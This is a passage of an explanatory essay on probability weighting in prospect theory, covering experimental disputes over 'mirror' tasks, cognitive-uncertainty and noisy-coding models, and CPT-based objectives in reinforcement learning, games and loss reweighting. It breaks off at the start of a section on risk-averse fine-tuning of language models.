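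Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, replied that the median for most individual mirrors did not change when he repeatedly resampled the data. The mean is also unrepresentative, since only about 3 per cent of the error-free participants gave a valuation near it for the mirror of a 10 per cent chance. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, answered that errors were on average three times as likely to go in the direction of prospect theory as against it, an asymmetry that medians do not show. But random answers would be lopsided too. On a scale from 0 to 25 dollars, nine in ten of them are above 2.50, so the asymmetry does not show that people share a systematic shortcut.

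Oprea has a better answer on the comprehension questions. He wrote them to teach the payment rule, and participants had to correct each error before going on, with no reward for being right the first time. For the mirrors, the error rate fell by more than half over the questions that could reveal confusion with a lottery. Only 12 per cent of all errors were made on the last question and were consistent with that confusion. He interprets the errors mostly as a sign of low effort, which is part of his own explanation. However, his questions about mirrors asked for the "chance" of each payment, which is an odd way to teach people that the payment did not depend on chance.

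Both sides accept that noisy answers can look like probability weighting, but they disagree about how much of the earlier evidence noise explains. The rate of senseless valuations suggests that Oprea's participants were unusually noisy, which makes them a poor sample for judging older experiments. A replication by Li, Liu, Niu and Wang also supports this. According to Wu (2025), over 90 per cent of participants valued mirrors at expected value when the experimenters explained the instructions aloud, compared with 61 per cent in a second study without the spoken explanation. In the first study, mean lottery valuations still showed the fourfold pattern and aversion to gambles with a possible loss. Wu is a party to the dispute, but the experiment was not his, and its result does not depend on using medians instead of means.

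The finding that mirrors reproduce nearly the whole pattern therefore seems to depend on unclear instructions, though people may still make errors when they value lotteries. Oprea had pointed out in 2024 that telling people the expected value would solve the mirror for them, but they would still have to work out how much they dislike the lottery's risk.

Choices between two options offer a cleaner test. Random answers pull the results towards an even split, so they cannot explain why 72 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a certain 5. The evidence from mirrors in such choices is mixed. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors. Data Colada describes one by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such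 difference with mirrors. Only half of Wu's participants took the 10 per cent lottery, so his result only partly supports prospect theory.

### Would errors without risk count against prospect theory?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce these errors but rejects Oprea's inference from them. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1979 that their decision weights have consequences nobody should accept as rational. They also based the theory on general principles of perception, comparing responses to money with responses to brightness, loudness and temperature. Finding the same distortions without risk would therefore support their theory, and complexity would help explain the weighting curve without replacing it.

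Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea reserves it for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas economists generally use it for whatever a person's choices reveal, including mistakes. In Oprea's sense, the claim that the curve is not a preference is close to what Kahneman and Tversky already thought. Wakker also notes that only one outcome of a lottery can occur, which is the reason for accepting the independence axiom, whereas every box in a mirror contributes to the payment.

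### Pulling answers towards a default

Complexity alone does not explain why errors should take the shape of an inverse S. In work published in 2023, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a mechanism based on cognitive uncertainty, which they define as people's uncertainty about their own best decision, given their preferences. Unsure people move their answers towards some default, and for probabilities a natural default is 50:50. Enke and Graeber give the example of Barack Obama, who was told by his intelligence officers that the probability of Osama bin Laden being in a compound in Pakistan was anything from 30 to 95 per cent, and replied that it was a coin flip.

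If $d$ is the default and $k$ the strength of the pull, the weight of a stated probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=(1-k)\,p+k\,d$$

This lies above $p$ when $p$ is less than $d$ and below it when $p$ is greater. But if $k$ is constant, it is a straight line and gives weight even to an impossible event. For it to form an inverse S, the pull toward $d$ must weaken near 0 and 1, where people are surer of themselves. Enke and Graeber found that the uncertainty people report varies systematically with the probability in the problem, and they use this to explain the shape. For example, let $d$ be one half and $k=4cp(1-p)$, which is zero at both ends and reaches $c$ in the middle. The slope of the curve is then $1+2c$ at the ends and $1-c$ at the centre. With $c=0.6$, these slopes are 2.2 and 0.4, so the curve is steep near impossibility and certainty and flatter between them.

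Models of noisy coding reach a similar curve from an assumption about perception. The brain registers a number imprecisely, much as it does a brightness, and allows for this by leaning towards values it considers likely beforehand. One version applies this to the log-odds, $\ell(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the person's prior expectation is a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, centred on $\ell(d)$. By Bayes' rule, the estimate is on average

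$$\gamma\,\ell(p)+(1-\gamma)\,\ell(d),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and turning this back into a probability gives

$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}},\qquad \delta=\left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

This curve has the same two-parameter form as Gonzalez and Wu's, but they interpret $\delta$ as a taste for gambling. Here, $\gamma$ measures how precise the signal is, and $\delta$ depends on the default. A good fit to the formula cannot show which interpretation is right.

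| Stated probability | Constant pull, k = 0.4 | Pull weaker at the ends, c = 0.6 | Noisy log-odds, γ = 0.6 | 1992 curve, gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The default in the first three columns of weights is one half. The noisy log-odds come close to the 1992 curve for small probabilities but give too much weight to moderate and large ones, because their curves cross the diagonal at the default, while the 1992 curve crosses it at 0.34. Setting $d$ to 0.34 lowers the weight of an even chance to 0.43 and that of a 90 per cent chance to 0.74, much nearer the data. But there is no obvious reason for a default of 0.34, whereas one half naturally expresses ignorance. An ordinary dislike of risk, added to a default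 of one half, could also lower the valuations.

Noise can produce the fourfold pattern without any default. Oprea cites a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which people only keep their valuation within the range of the prizes. An error in valuing a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars can then lower the valuation by at most 2.50 dollars but raise it by as much as 22.50, so the average valuation is too high.

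### Telling the explanations apart

In prospect theory, a person gives a 10 per cent chance the same weight however confident they feel and however hard the problem is to work out. Under cognitive uncertainty, less confident people should have flatter curves, and describing the same probabilities in a more complicated way should also flatten the curve. People should also respond too little to probabilities when they update beliefs or make forecasts. Enke and Graeber tested these predictions by asking people how sure they were and by making some problems more complex. Oprea reports that their results support the idea that probability weighting, errors in forming expectations and failures to update beliefs correctly have a common source.

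Noisy coding also predicts that people whose answers vary more when they repeat a problem will distort probabilities more. If people also learn from experience which probabilities are common, a long run of small probabilities should lower the default and move the point where the curve crosses the diagonal. The 1979 and 1992 formulas include no mechanism for this shift.

In Oprea's main experiment, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion were stronger among people who contradicted themselves on repeated tasks, decided quickly or doubted their own answers. This held equally for lotteries and mirrors, and training in mathematics made little difference. Both mechanisms predict the link with inconsistency or doubt, but carelessness would also produce it, because it makes answers inconsistent and moves their average towards the middle of the scale.

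The median distinguishes these possibilities better than the correlations do. It shifts if most people pull their answers towards a default, but stays close to the accurate value if a minority answers at random and the rest are accurate. Among Oprea's error-free participants, the median shifted for lotteries but not for most mirrors. This favours occasional carelessness as the explanation for the errors in mirrors. It also favours a more widespread cause in lotteries, which could be a pull towards a default or a genuine attitude to risk.

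A person's stated doubt is not enough to distinguish between those two either. Enke and Graeber allow that cognitive uncertainty may come from not knowing one's own preferences as well as from trouble combining the numbers. For example, they say they understand the trade-off between return and risk but are not fully certain what share of their money to hold in equities.

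## Reinforcement learning with a prospect-theory objective

An engineer can write the weighting curve into an objective, whatever its cause. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode. Training normally maximises the expected return. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) maximised the CPT value of the return instead. They argued that a system built to serve people, such as a network of traffic lights, should be optimised for the way people judge its results.

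### From expected return to CPT value

Let $R$ be the return, measured from a reference point. Write $v^{+}(R)$ for the value of a gain, counting losses as zero, and $v^{-}(R)$ for the felt size of a loss, counting gains as zero. The objective is then

$$\mathrm{CPT}(R)=\int_0^{\infty}w^{+}\big(P(v^{+}(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{\infty}w^{-}\big(P(v^{-}(R)>z)\big)\,dz$$

This form of the 1992 formula also covers returns with a continuous range. The average of a nonnegative quantity equals the area under its tail probability, the chance that it exceeds $z$. For a 10 per cent chance of a gain with value 10, the tail probability is 0.1 for every $z$ below 10, so the area is 1. Replacing 0.1 with its weight on the 1992 curve, 0.19, raises the area to 1.9. If $w$ leaves probabilities unchanged and $v$ is the return itself, the formula gives the expected return. Other choices of $w$ give measures of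 risk such as conditional value at risk, an average over the worst outcomes.

### Estimating it from sorted returns

The agent does not know the probabilities in this formula, but it can run its policy $n$ times and treat each return as having probability $1/n$. Prashanth and colleagues sort the returns from lowest to highest and weight them by rank. If the $i$-th lowest return is a gain, its decision weight is

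$$w^{+}\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)-w^{+}\Big(\frac{n-i}{n}\Big)$$

and if it is a loss, its weight is $w^{-}(i/n)-w^{-}((i-1)/n)$. Suppose five episodes return −20, −5, 5, 10 and 40. With the 1992 medians, the calculation is:

| Return | Value | Decision weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −31.4 | w⁻(0.2) = 0.257 | −8.07 |
| −5 | −9.3 | w⁻(0.4) − w⁻(0.2) = 0.135 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 4.1 | w⁺(0.6) − w⁺(0.4) = 0.104 | 0.43 |
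| 10 | 7.6 | w⁺(0.4) − w⁺(0.2) = 0.109 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 25.7 | w⁺(0.2) = 0.261 | 6.70 |

The mean return is 6, but the estimated CPT value is −1.4, about as bad as a certain loss of 0.6. With equal weights of 0.2 the total would be −0.7, so loss aversion makes it negative and the weighting roughly doubles it. (The 2015 paper prints the sum for gains with each weight attached to the next return down, which leaves out the largest. That makes no difference in the limit, but here it would give −6.9.)

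Small batches bias the estimate. A single return always gets the weight $w(1)=1$, so averaging many one-episode estimates gives the expected value of $v$ with undistorted probabilities. With five episodes, a top prize that has a 1 per cent chance is missing from 95 per cent of batches. When it does appear, its estimated chance is at least 20 per cent. Its average weight over all batches is about 0.013, compared with 0.055 under the 1992 curve. An agent trained this way would hardly overweight rare prizes. Similarly, people who sample a gamble only a few times seldom overweight them.

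Prashanth and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true CPT value as the number of episodes grows, and they bound the number of episodes needed. For a weighting function with a limited slope, halving the error takes four times as many episodes, as in ordinary averaging. The 1992 curve is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, and for $\gamma$ = 0.61 their bound implies nearly ten times as many. Prelec's curve rises too sharply from zero for this bound to apply, but a separate result covers it when the return has finitely many possible values.

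### Searching with random perturbations

To improve the policy, the agent must know how the CPT value changes with each policy parameter. Prashanth and colleagues could estimate the value but had no formula for its slope, so they used simultaneous perturbation. This method changes every parameter at once by a small amount $\delta$, with a random sign for each, and runs a batch of episodes. It then reverses all the signs and runs a second batch.

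If a policy has parameters 1.0 and 2.0, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the random signs are plus and minus, the two trial policies are (1.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 2.1). If their estimated CPT values are 3.0 and 2.6, the difference is 0.4. Dividing this by the difference in each parameter, 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second, gives estimated slopes of +2 and −2. Either estimate may be wrong because both parameters changed at once, but the errors tend to cancel over many random draws. The method needs only two batches per step, however many parameters the policy has.

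The search converges with probability one to the set of points where no small permitted change improves the CPT value to first order. Such a point need not be the best policy. The proof requires the perturbations to shrink and the batches to grow quickly enough for the estimator's bias to disappear, because dividing by a small $\delta$ magnifies any bias that remains.

### The traffic lights

Prashanth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road network. The reference point for each route was its delay under fixed-time traffic lights, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. They trained three controllers for 200 steps each. One minimised the average delay, another applied the value function without probability weighting, and the third used the full CPT value. They ran each policy in 100 new simulations and computed the CPT value of the delays, averaged over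 routes and weighted by traffic.

The controller trained on the CPT value scored highest on that measure, followed by the one that used the value function alone and then the one trained on average delay. The fixed-time lights scored −46.14. Since only the winner was trained to maximise the CPT value, this ranking is evidence that the search works, but not that drivers would prefer the winner. No drivers took part, and the parameters came from 25 students choosing between gambles for money. Drivers also learn about delays mostly by experience, and people who learn that way often choose as if they underweight rare events. A controller that overweights rare delays could therefore distort their probabilities in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount.

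Prashanth and colleagues also give a reason for the objective that does not depend on satisfying human preferences. An agent that maximises expected value prefers a certain 11 dollars to a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000, which is worth 10 on average. If the true chance is 0.2 per cent, it should prefer the gamble. They suggest that overweighting small probabilities can allow for such modelling errors. In this example, overweighting makes the agent choose the gamble at either probability, but only because it values the gamble at far more than 11 dollars. With linear value and the 1992 curve, the gamble is worth about 145 dollars at the lower chance and 218 at the higher. If the certain amount were 180 dollars, the error would again change the choice. Overweighting also increases the error's effect on the gamble's value from 10 dollars to 73.

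### A gradient for the CPT value

A common way to train a policy for expected return uses the policy-gradient theorem, which gives the slope of the objective as an average over episodes:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H_t)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the history up to that point. The sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the episode's actions more likely, and the return decides how strongly to move that way, or away from it. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they later revised, prove that the CPT value has a gradient of the same form. The return $R$ gives way to $\varphi(R)$, where

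$$\varphi(r)=\int_0^{v^{+}(r)}w^{+\prime}\big(P(v^{+}(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^{v^{-}(r)}w^{-\prime}\big(P(v^{-}(R)>z)\big)\,dz$$

and $w'$ is the slope of the weighting function. Roughly, $\varphi(r)$ measures how much the CPT value would gain if the return $r$ became slightly more likely. Without distortion the slope is 1 everywhere, so $\varphi(r)$ is just $v(r)$.

Sorted returns provide the estimate again. Each step up from one sorted value to the next is multiplied by the slope of $w$ at the share of episodes that reached the higher value. In the earlier example, the values of the three gains are 4.12, 7.59 and 25.69, and 60, 40 and 20 per cent of episodes reached them. For the return of 40,

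$$\varphi(40)\approx 0.558\times 4.12+0.505\times 3.46+0.632\times 18.11\approx 15.5$$

The other returns follow in the same way:

| Return | −20 | −5 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in the CPT update | −22.7 | −5.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 15.5 |

In ordinary training, the episode that returned 40 would have twice the influence of the one that returned −20. Here the bad episode has about one and a half times the influence of the good one. (Lepel and Barakat's algorithm uses separate batches for the multipliers and the update, but their own code uses one batch for both, as this example does.)

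Lepel and Barakat compared the two methods on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. An agent starts in one corner, receives a small penalty for each move and finishes when it reaches a diagonal line of cells. All those cells give the same average reward, but the middle one's reward is fixed and the others' vary. Over ten runs at each size, the perturbation method did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient held up. Lepel and Barakat had tuned the step sizes of both methods and put more weight on this trend than on the scores. The trend fits their analysis, in which the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters for the policy gradient, and with the number of parameters itself for the perturbation method.

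Their guarantees, like the earlier ones, are for points where the slope is zero, not for the best possible policy. They also exclude the 1992 curve and Prelec's, because $w'$ is infinite at the ends of both curves. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting a small piece off each end and stretching the rest to fit, but this reduces the extra weight that the steep ends give to rare outcomes. For example, cutting 1 per cent from each end of the 1992 curve for gains lowers the weight of a 1 per cent chance from 0.055 to 0.030.

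In another test, the agent chooses between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and then faces the same amounts as losses. The CPT agent takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, as people tend to. The value function alone explains both choices, without the probability weighting $w$. Its exponent is 0.6, so the certain 2 is worth 1.52, while the even chance of 5 is worth 1.31 when its probability is unweighted.

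### Why the problem no longer splits into steps

Much of reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the expected return from a state equals the expected reward now plus the expected return from the next state. An agent can therefore start at the last step, find the best action there and work backwards. This works because an average of averages is the overall average. For example, if an agent must win two fair coin flips to receive a prize of 100, the gamble is worth 50 after the first win and 25 at the start.

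Multiplying the weights of successive chances does not generally give the weight of their combined probability. Two successive 50 per cent chances combine to 25 per cent, which has a weight of 0.29 on the 1992 curve, but weighting each stage separately gives 0.42 × 0.42, or 0.18. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) identifies this as the main obstacle to solving a casino model that Barberis published in 2012, in which a gambler with CPT preferences decides after each bet whether to leave. An alternative to solving the model backward from the last bet is to compare every possible plan, but a visit of up to $T$ bets has $2^{T(T+1)/2}$ plans, which is 32,768 for the five bets that Barberis considered and about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ for ten.

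The best action may also depend on the rewards the agent has already received in the episode. A reward of 10 is a gain for an agent at its reference point, but only reduces the loss for an agent that is 30 below it. Lepel and Barakat prove that the current state, the time and the total reward so far are enough for the agent to act optimally.

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, keep a recursion by changing the objective. They apply the CPT formula at every step to the immediate cost plus the discounted value of what follows. The result is no longer the CPT value of the total. Applying the value function repeatedly distorts even amounts that are certain. With an exponent of 0.88, a sure reward of 100 shrinks to about 3.6 after ten steps, even without discounting.

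Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested two versions of a reinforcement-learning method based on cumulative prospect theory (CPT) on grids where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding costly obstacles. On the larger grid, the two CPT agents entered the lowest-cost obstacle an average of 0.01 and 1.87 times per run, compared with 29.82 times for an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning to minimise expected cost. The researchers concluded that the CPT agents behaved more like a human user, but they did not observe any human users on the grids. The gap also does not isolate the effect of prospect theory, because the CPT agents had an advantage in training that ordinary Q-learning lacks: they sampled several possible next states and moved to the one with the lowest cost.

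### Policies that have to randomise

An agent that maximises expected return never needs to randomise, because a mixture of two actions earns the weighted average of their expected returns. Lepel and Barakat show with a small example that an agent maximising the CPT value may need to. Action A pays 1 for certain, while B pays 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The value function is linear, and the weighting function rises steeply to 0.5 at a probability of 10 per cent, then more slowly to 1.

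| Policy | Chance of 1.5 | Chance of nothing | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Always B | 50% | 50% | 1.08 |
| B one time in five | 10% | 10% | 1.19 |

Choosing B one time in five creates exactly the 10 per cent chance that this curve overweights most. The curve is extreme, since the 1992 curve gives that chance a weight of only 0.19. The example therefore proves that randomising can be necessary, but it doesn't show that randomising matters much when the weights resemble people's. When Lepel and Barakat trained agents on this problem, the learned policies approached the right mixture as the batches grew, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size.

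### Plans that the agent abandons

The two-round game from the 1979 experiments, in which a player who survives the first round takes 3,000 or gambles for 4,000, shows what happens when an agent evaluates its plan again partway through. The 1992 medians give these certainty equivalents:

| When the agent evaluates | Take the 3,000 | Gamble for 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 737 | 868 |
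| After surviving it | 3,000 | 2,270 |

Before the game, the agent chooses between a 25 per cent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 per cent chance of the larger one. The weights are close (0.29 and 0.26), so it prefers the larger prize. After the first round, it chooses between the smaller prize for certain and an 80 per cent chance of the larger one, with weights of 1 and 0.61. It therefore plans to gamble but then takes the certain prize, even though its plan had already allowed for reaching this point. Under expected utility, the first round would scale the values of both options equally, so the agent would keep to its plan.

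*When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* describes three kinds of gambler. A naive gambler does not foresee the change of mind and keeps revising the plan. A precommitted gambler foresees it and can bind themselves to the original plan, which here means gambling for the 4,000. A sophisticated gambler foresees it but cannot commit, so they choose now based on what they know they will do later. In this game, they would value the first round at 737 because they know they will take the 3,000. In the casino, a gambler may enter planning to leave after early losses and play on after wins, which limits the loss and keeps a small chance of a large win. Once behind, a naive gambler finds a new long shot attractive and stays.

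The methods of Prashanth and colleagues and of Lepel and Barakat produce a precommitted agent. They score a whole policy from the start of the episode, and the agent then follows it without replanning. The inconsistency returns if the agent replans during an episode, or if a developer retrains it from the middle of one with the same objective and reference point.

### Prospect-theory agents in games

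In a game, a player's outcomes depend on what someone else does, so the weighting function acts on beliefs about the opponent. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated seven games with two players and two actions each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in runs of 50,000 rounds. One type of agent represented an AI system and learned to maximise expected reward. Two other types represented people. The first learned ordinary reward estimates but applied the 1992 formulas to them when choosing, and the second knew the payoffs from the start. The reference point followed the agent's own recent rewards, its opponent's recent rewards, or the value the agent expected.

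Prospect-theory preferences seldom changed the learner's choices when one action was clearly better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they altered a negligible share of choices, and most pairs of players ended up defecting. In repeated Matching Pennies, where neither action is better, they altered nearly 10 per cent of choices, and in a variant called Ochs' game they altered almost half under two of the reference points. These changes had no consistent effect on who won, and Waldner and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for either the prospect-theory learner or the expected-reward learner. The prospect-theory learner never beat a different type of opponent in Battle of the Sexes, but it did better than the expected-reward learner in some versions of Chicken.

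Some results reflect the agents' design more than prospect theory. In the one-off version of Chicken, two informed players collided in every round, each losing 10, because each assumed that the other would give way. These players also treat the opponent's reply as certain, so probability weighting has no effect on their choices. Crawford's game is designed so that players who violate the independence axiom have no equilibrium, but all the pairs settled on fixed actions. Two expected-reward learners, for whom an equilibrium does exist, also settled on fixed actions, so learning noise could explain the other pairs' behavior too.

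### The borrowed curve

All these researchers assumed a human weighting curve rather than measuring it in the task they studied. Prashanth and colleagues, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, and Waldner and colleagues used the medians from the 1992 experiment. Lepel and Barakat assume the designer already knows both functions, perhaps from a survey, and leave for later work the problem of learning them from people's choices. A different curve, such as the much milder one from the racetrack, could lead to different policies.

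An ordinary objective can produce some human-looking behaviour, so seeing such behaviour in an agent does not confirm the assumption either. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents that maximise expected discounted reward, with no loss aversion or probability weighting in the model, but stop for good if their wealth falls to zero. In one case, a safe action adds 1 and a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise takes away 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy is to take the safe action whenever a single loss would cause ruin. Far from ruin, losing 30 lowers the agent's expected future reward by about 2.23 times as much as winning 24 raises it, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. Part of that ratio comes from the loss being larger than the win, but Chen proves that it exceeds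 1 even when they are equal. When both actions lose on average, the same kind of agent takes the risky action near ruin, because only a win can postpone it.

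## Giving extreme losses or rewards more weight in training

The weighting function can also apply to training examples instead of episodes. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, and its loss on each example measures how wrong it was. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. In *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019), Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar used a prospect-theory curve to reweight that average, and suggested that the resulting models might treat groups of people more fairly.

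### Reweighting the average loss

Let $F(\ell)$ be the share of examples whose loss is at most $\ell$. The objective to minimise is

$$R_H=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;w'\big(F(\ell)\big)\big]$$

where $w'$ is the slope of the weighting curve at the loss's rank. A straight curve gives the ordinary average. An inverse S is steep at both ends, so the smallest and largest losses gain weight and those in the middle lose it. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar left out the reference point and the value function, so their objective contains no loss aversion.

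To avoid the infinitely steep ends of the 1992 curve, they used a cubic:

$$w(p)=\frac{3-3b}{a^2-a+1}\big(p^3-(a+1)p^2+ap\big)+p$$

The cubic crosses the diagonal at $a$ and becomes straighter as $b$ approaches 1. With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.3, the settings used in two of the three experiments, its slope is $8.4p^2-8.4p+2.4$. The slope is 2.4 at the ends and 0.3 in the middle, so no example can count for more than 2.4 times its usual share. The cubic gives a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome a weight of 0.11, the same as the 1992 curve for losses, but it gives a 1 per cent chance only 0.024, compared with 0.040 on the 1992 curve.

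Suppose a model's losses on five examples are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 4.0. Each weight below is the rise in the cubic over that example's fifth of the ranking:

| Loss | Ordinary weight | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The average loss rises from 1.16 to 1.56. The example that the model already gets right gains as much weight as the one it gets badly wrong, but the effects on training differ. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers, an example's pull on the model's score is its weight multiplied by $1-e^{-\ell}$. This factor is about 0.10 for a loss of 0.1 and 0.98 for a loss of 4, so most of the extra pull comes from the large loss. (The published training rule uses the slope at each example's own rank, which in a batch of five gives the smallest loss a weight of 0.21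 and the largest 0.48. The difference fades in large batches.)

Reweighting can change which model an objective selects. In Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's example, one model has no loss 95 per cent of the time and a loss of 100 otherwise, while another always has a loss of 5.01. The first has the lower average, 5, but its reweighted loss is about 11, so the reweighted objective selects the second.

Their training method treats the weights as fixed during each update, although an update can change the ranking. They called it a heuristic and left finding a provable method as an open problem. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2023) later gave an algorithm for linear models that provably approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum, though not necessarily the best such point.

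### The fairness experiments

The first experiment used artificial data with 2,000 training examples. The answers in a minority of cases, about 5 per cent, followed a different rule from the rest. Compared with ordinary least squares, reweighting lowered the loss on this minority but raised the average loss.

In the second experiment, the model predicted whether people would reoffend, using the COMPAS dataset. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar divided people by each of seven attributes and recorded the error rate of the worse-off group. These rates were more alike under the reweighted objective, but the model also made more errors. More equal error rates that come with more errors are not clearly better for the groups they are meant to protect.

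In the third, a neural network classified faces as male or female, and the researchers compared its results for white people and others over ten training runs:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Standard deviation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8767 | 0.8751 | 0.005 |
| Difference in positive predictions | −0.088 | −0.083 | 0.022 |
| Difference in true-positive rates | −0.050 | −0.044 | 0.026 |

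Both group differences shrank slightly, but every change was smaller than one standard deviation. Ten runs are too few to separate changes of this size from chance, so the experiment gives little support to the fairness claim.

### The reviewers' questions

NeurIPS accepted *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* in 2019 and published three reviews of it. One reviewer asked why human risk perception should be the standard for fairness. The reviewer noted that people are poor at producing random numbers, for instance, and argued that their exaggerated view of rare events does not make it fair to minimise that exaggeration. Another reviewer understood why the objective would avoid drastic losses, but not why those losses would fall on minorities.

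Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar agreed that human risk measures are not necessarily fair. They argued that avoiding drastic losses protects every group, including minorities, and said their experiments were meant to test whether this made models fairer. Their method also has a practical advantage over one a reviewer had suggested, because it needs no information about group membership during training. But reweighting helps a minority only if its members have unusually large losses. The artificial data guaranteed this by giving the minority a different rule from the majority. If the largest losses come from mislabelled examples instead, the extra weight makes the model fit the wrong labels more closely.

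The third reviewer doubted that training losses resemble the monetary losses used to measure people's probability weighting. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar replied that they were assuming an ideal model would share people's risk preferences, such as an aversion to drastic losses. They added in the published paper that a training loss is usually an upper bound on the error that matters, so an aversion to large values should carry over. This supports avoiding large losses, but not using the human weighting curve to do so. A classifier can make the same mistake with a loss of 1 or 4, and the difference reflects its confidence rather than how much harm the mistake does.

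The same reviewer asked whether a plain measure of the worst losses would do as well, and whether extra weight on the best results might cause unfairness. The final paper compares that measure with the prospect-theory curve on the artificial data. When the measure focused on a small share of the largest losses, it reduced the minority's loss more than the curve did, but the majority's loss was higher. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS called the paper borderline and asked for a clearer reason to apply prospect theory to training losses.

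### Weighting one tail or both

That plain measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. For a loss $L$ with a continuous distribution,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid L\ge Q_\beta(L)\big]$$

where $Q_\beta$ is the level that a share $\beta$ of losses do not exceed. With $\beta$ = 0.9, it is the average of the worst tenth. In the five-loss example, the CVaR of the worst 40 per cent gives the losses of 0.9 and 4.0 half the weight each and ignores the others, for an average of 2.45.

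CVaR belongs to a family called distortion risk measures, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, define as weighted averages of quantiles:

$$R_\psi(L)=\int_0^1 Q_p(L)\,d\psi(p)$$

The function $\psi$ sets how much weight each part of the ranking gets. Spreading the weight evenly gives the ordinary average. Placing it all on one quantile gives value at risk, which ignores how far outputs go beyond that quantile. If nine tenths of outputs have a toxicity score of at most 0.3, the value at risk at the 90% level is the same whether the rest score 0.35 or 0.95. CVaR distinguishes these cases because it averages over the whole tail.

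Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's objective also fits this formula, with their cubic as $\psi$. The difference is that CVaR's weights never fall as losses increase, while those of an inverse S fall and then rise again. Consider two models:

| Model | Average loss | Reweighted by the cubic | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5 on every example | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Loss of 0 on 10% of examples, 5.8 on the rest | 5.22 | 4.64 | 5.80 |

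The cubic overweights rare excellent results, so it favours the second model even though that model is worse on average and on nine examples in ten. The same preference makes people buy lottery tickets. A developer who only wants to avoid disasters has no reason to build this preference into the training objective.

One-sided weights have mathematical advantages too. Xiao and colleagues report that these weights keep the objective convex in the problems they study, while human-aligned weights do not. CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, so adding a fixed amount to every loss raises the risk by that amount, and the risk of two combined losses is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that the CPT value usually fails both conditions.

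An objective that concentrates on the worst cases averages over few examples. The worst 1 per cent of 1,000 examples is only ten, so a few bad labels among them can distort the result. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, note that methods based on the largest losses are still vulnerable to this problem, and that researchers have developed more robust versions.

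### Training on the worst outputs

Language-model research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used one-sided weights. Of the four proposals below, three are meant to avoid harmful or otherwise low-scoring outputs, and the fourth is meant to keep a model from changing too much during training. None is presented as a description of how people perceive probability.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In place of the average return they maximised

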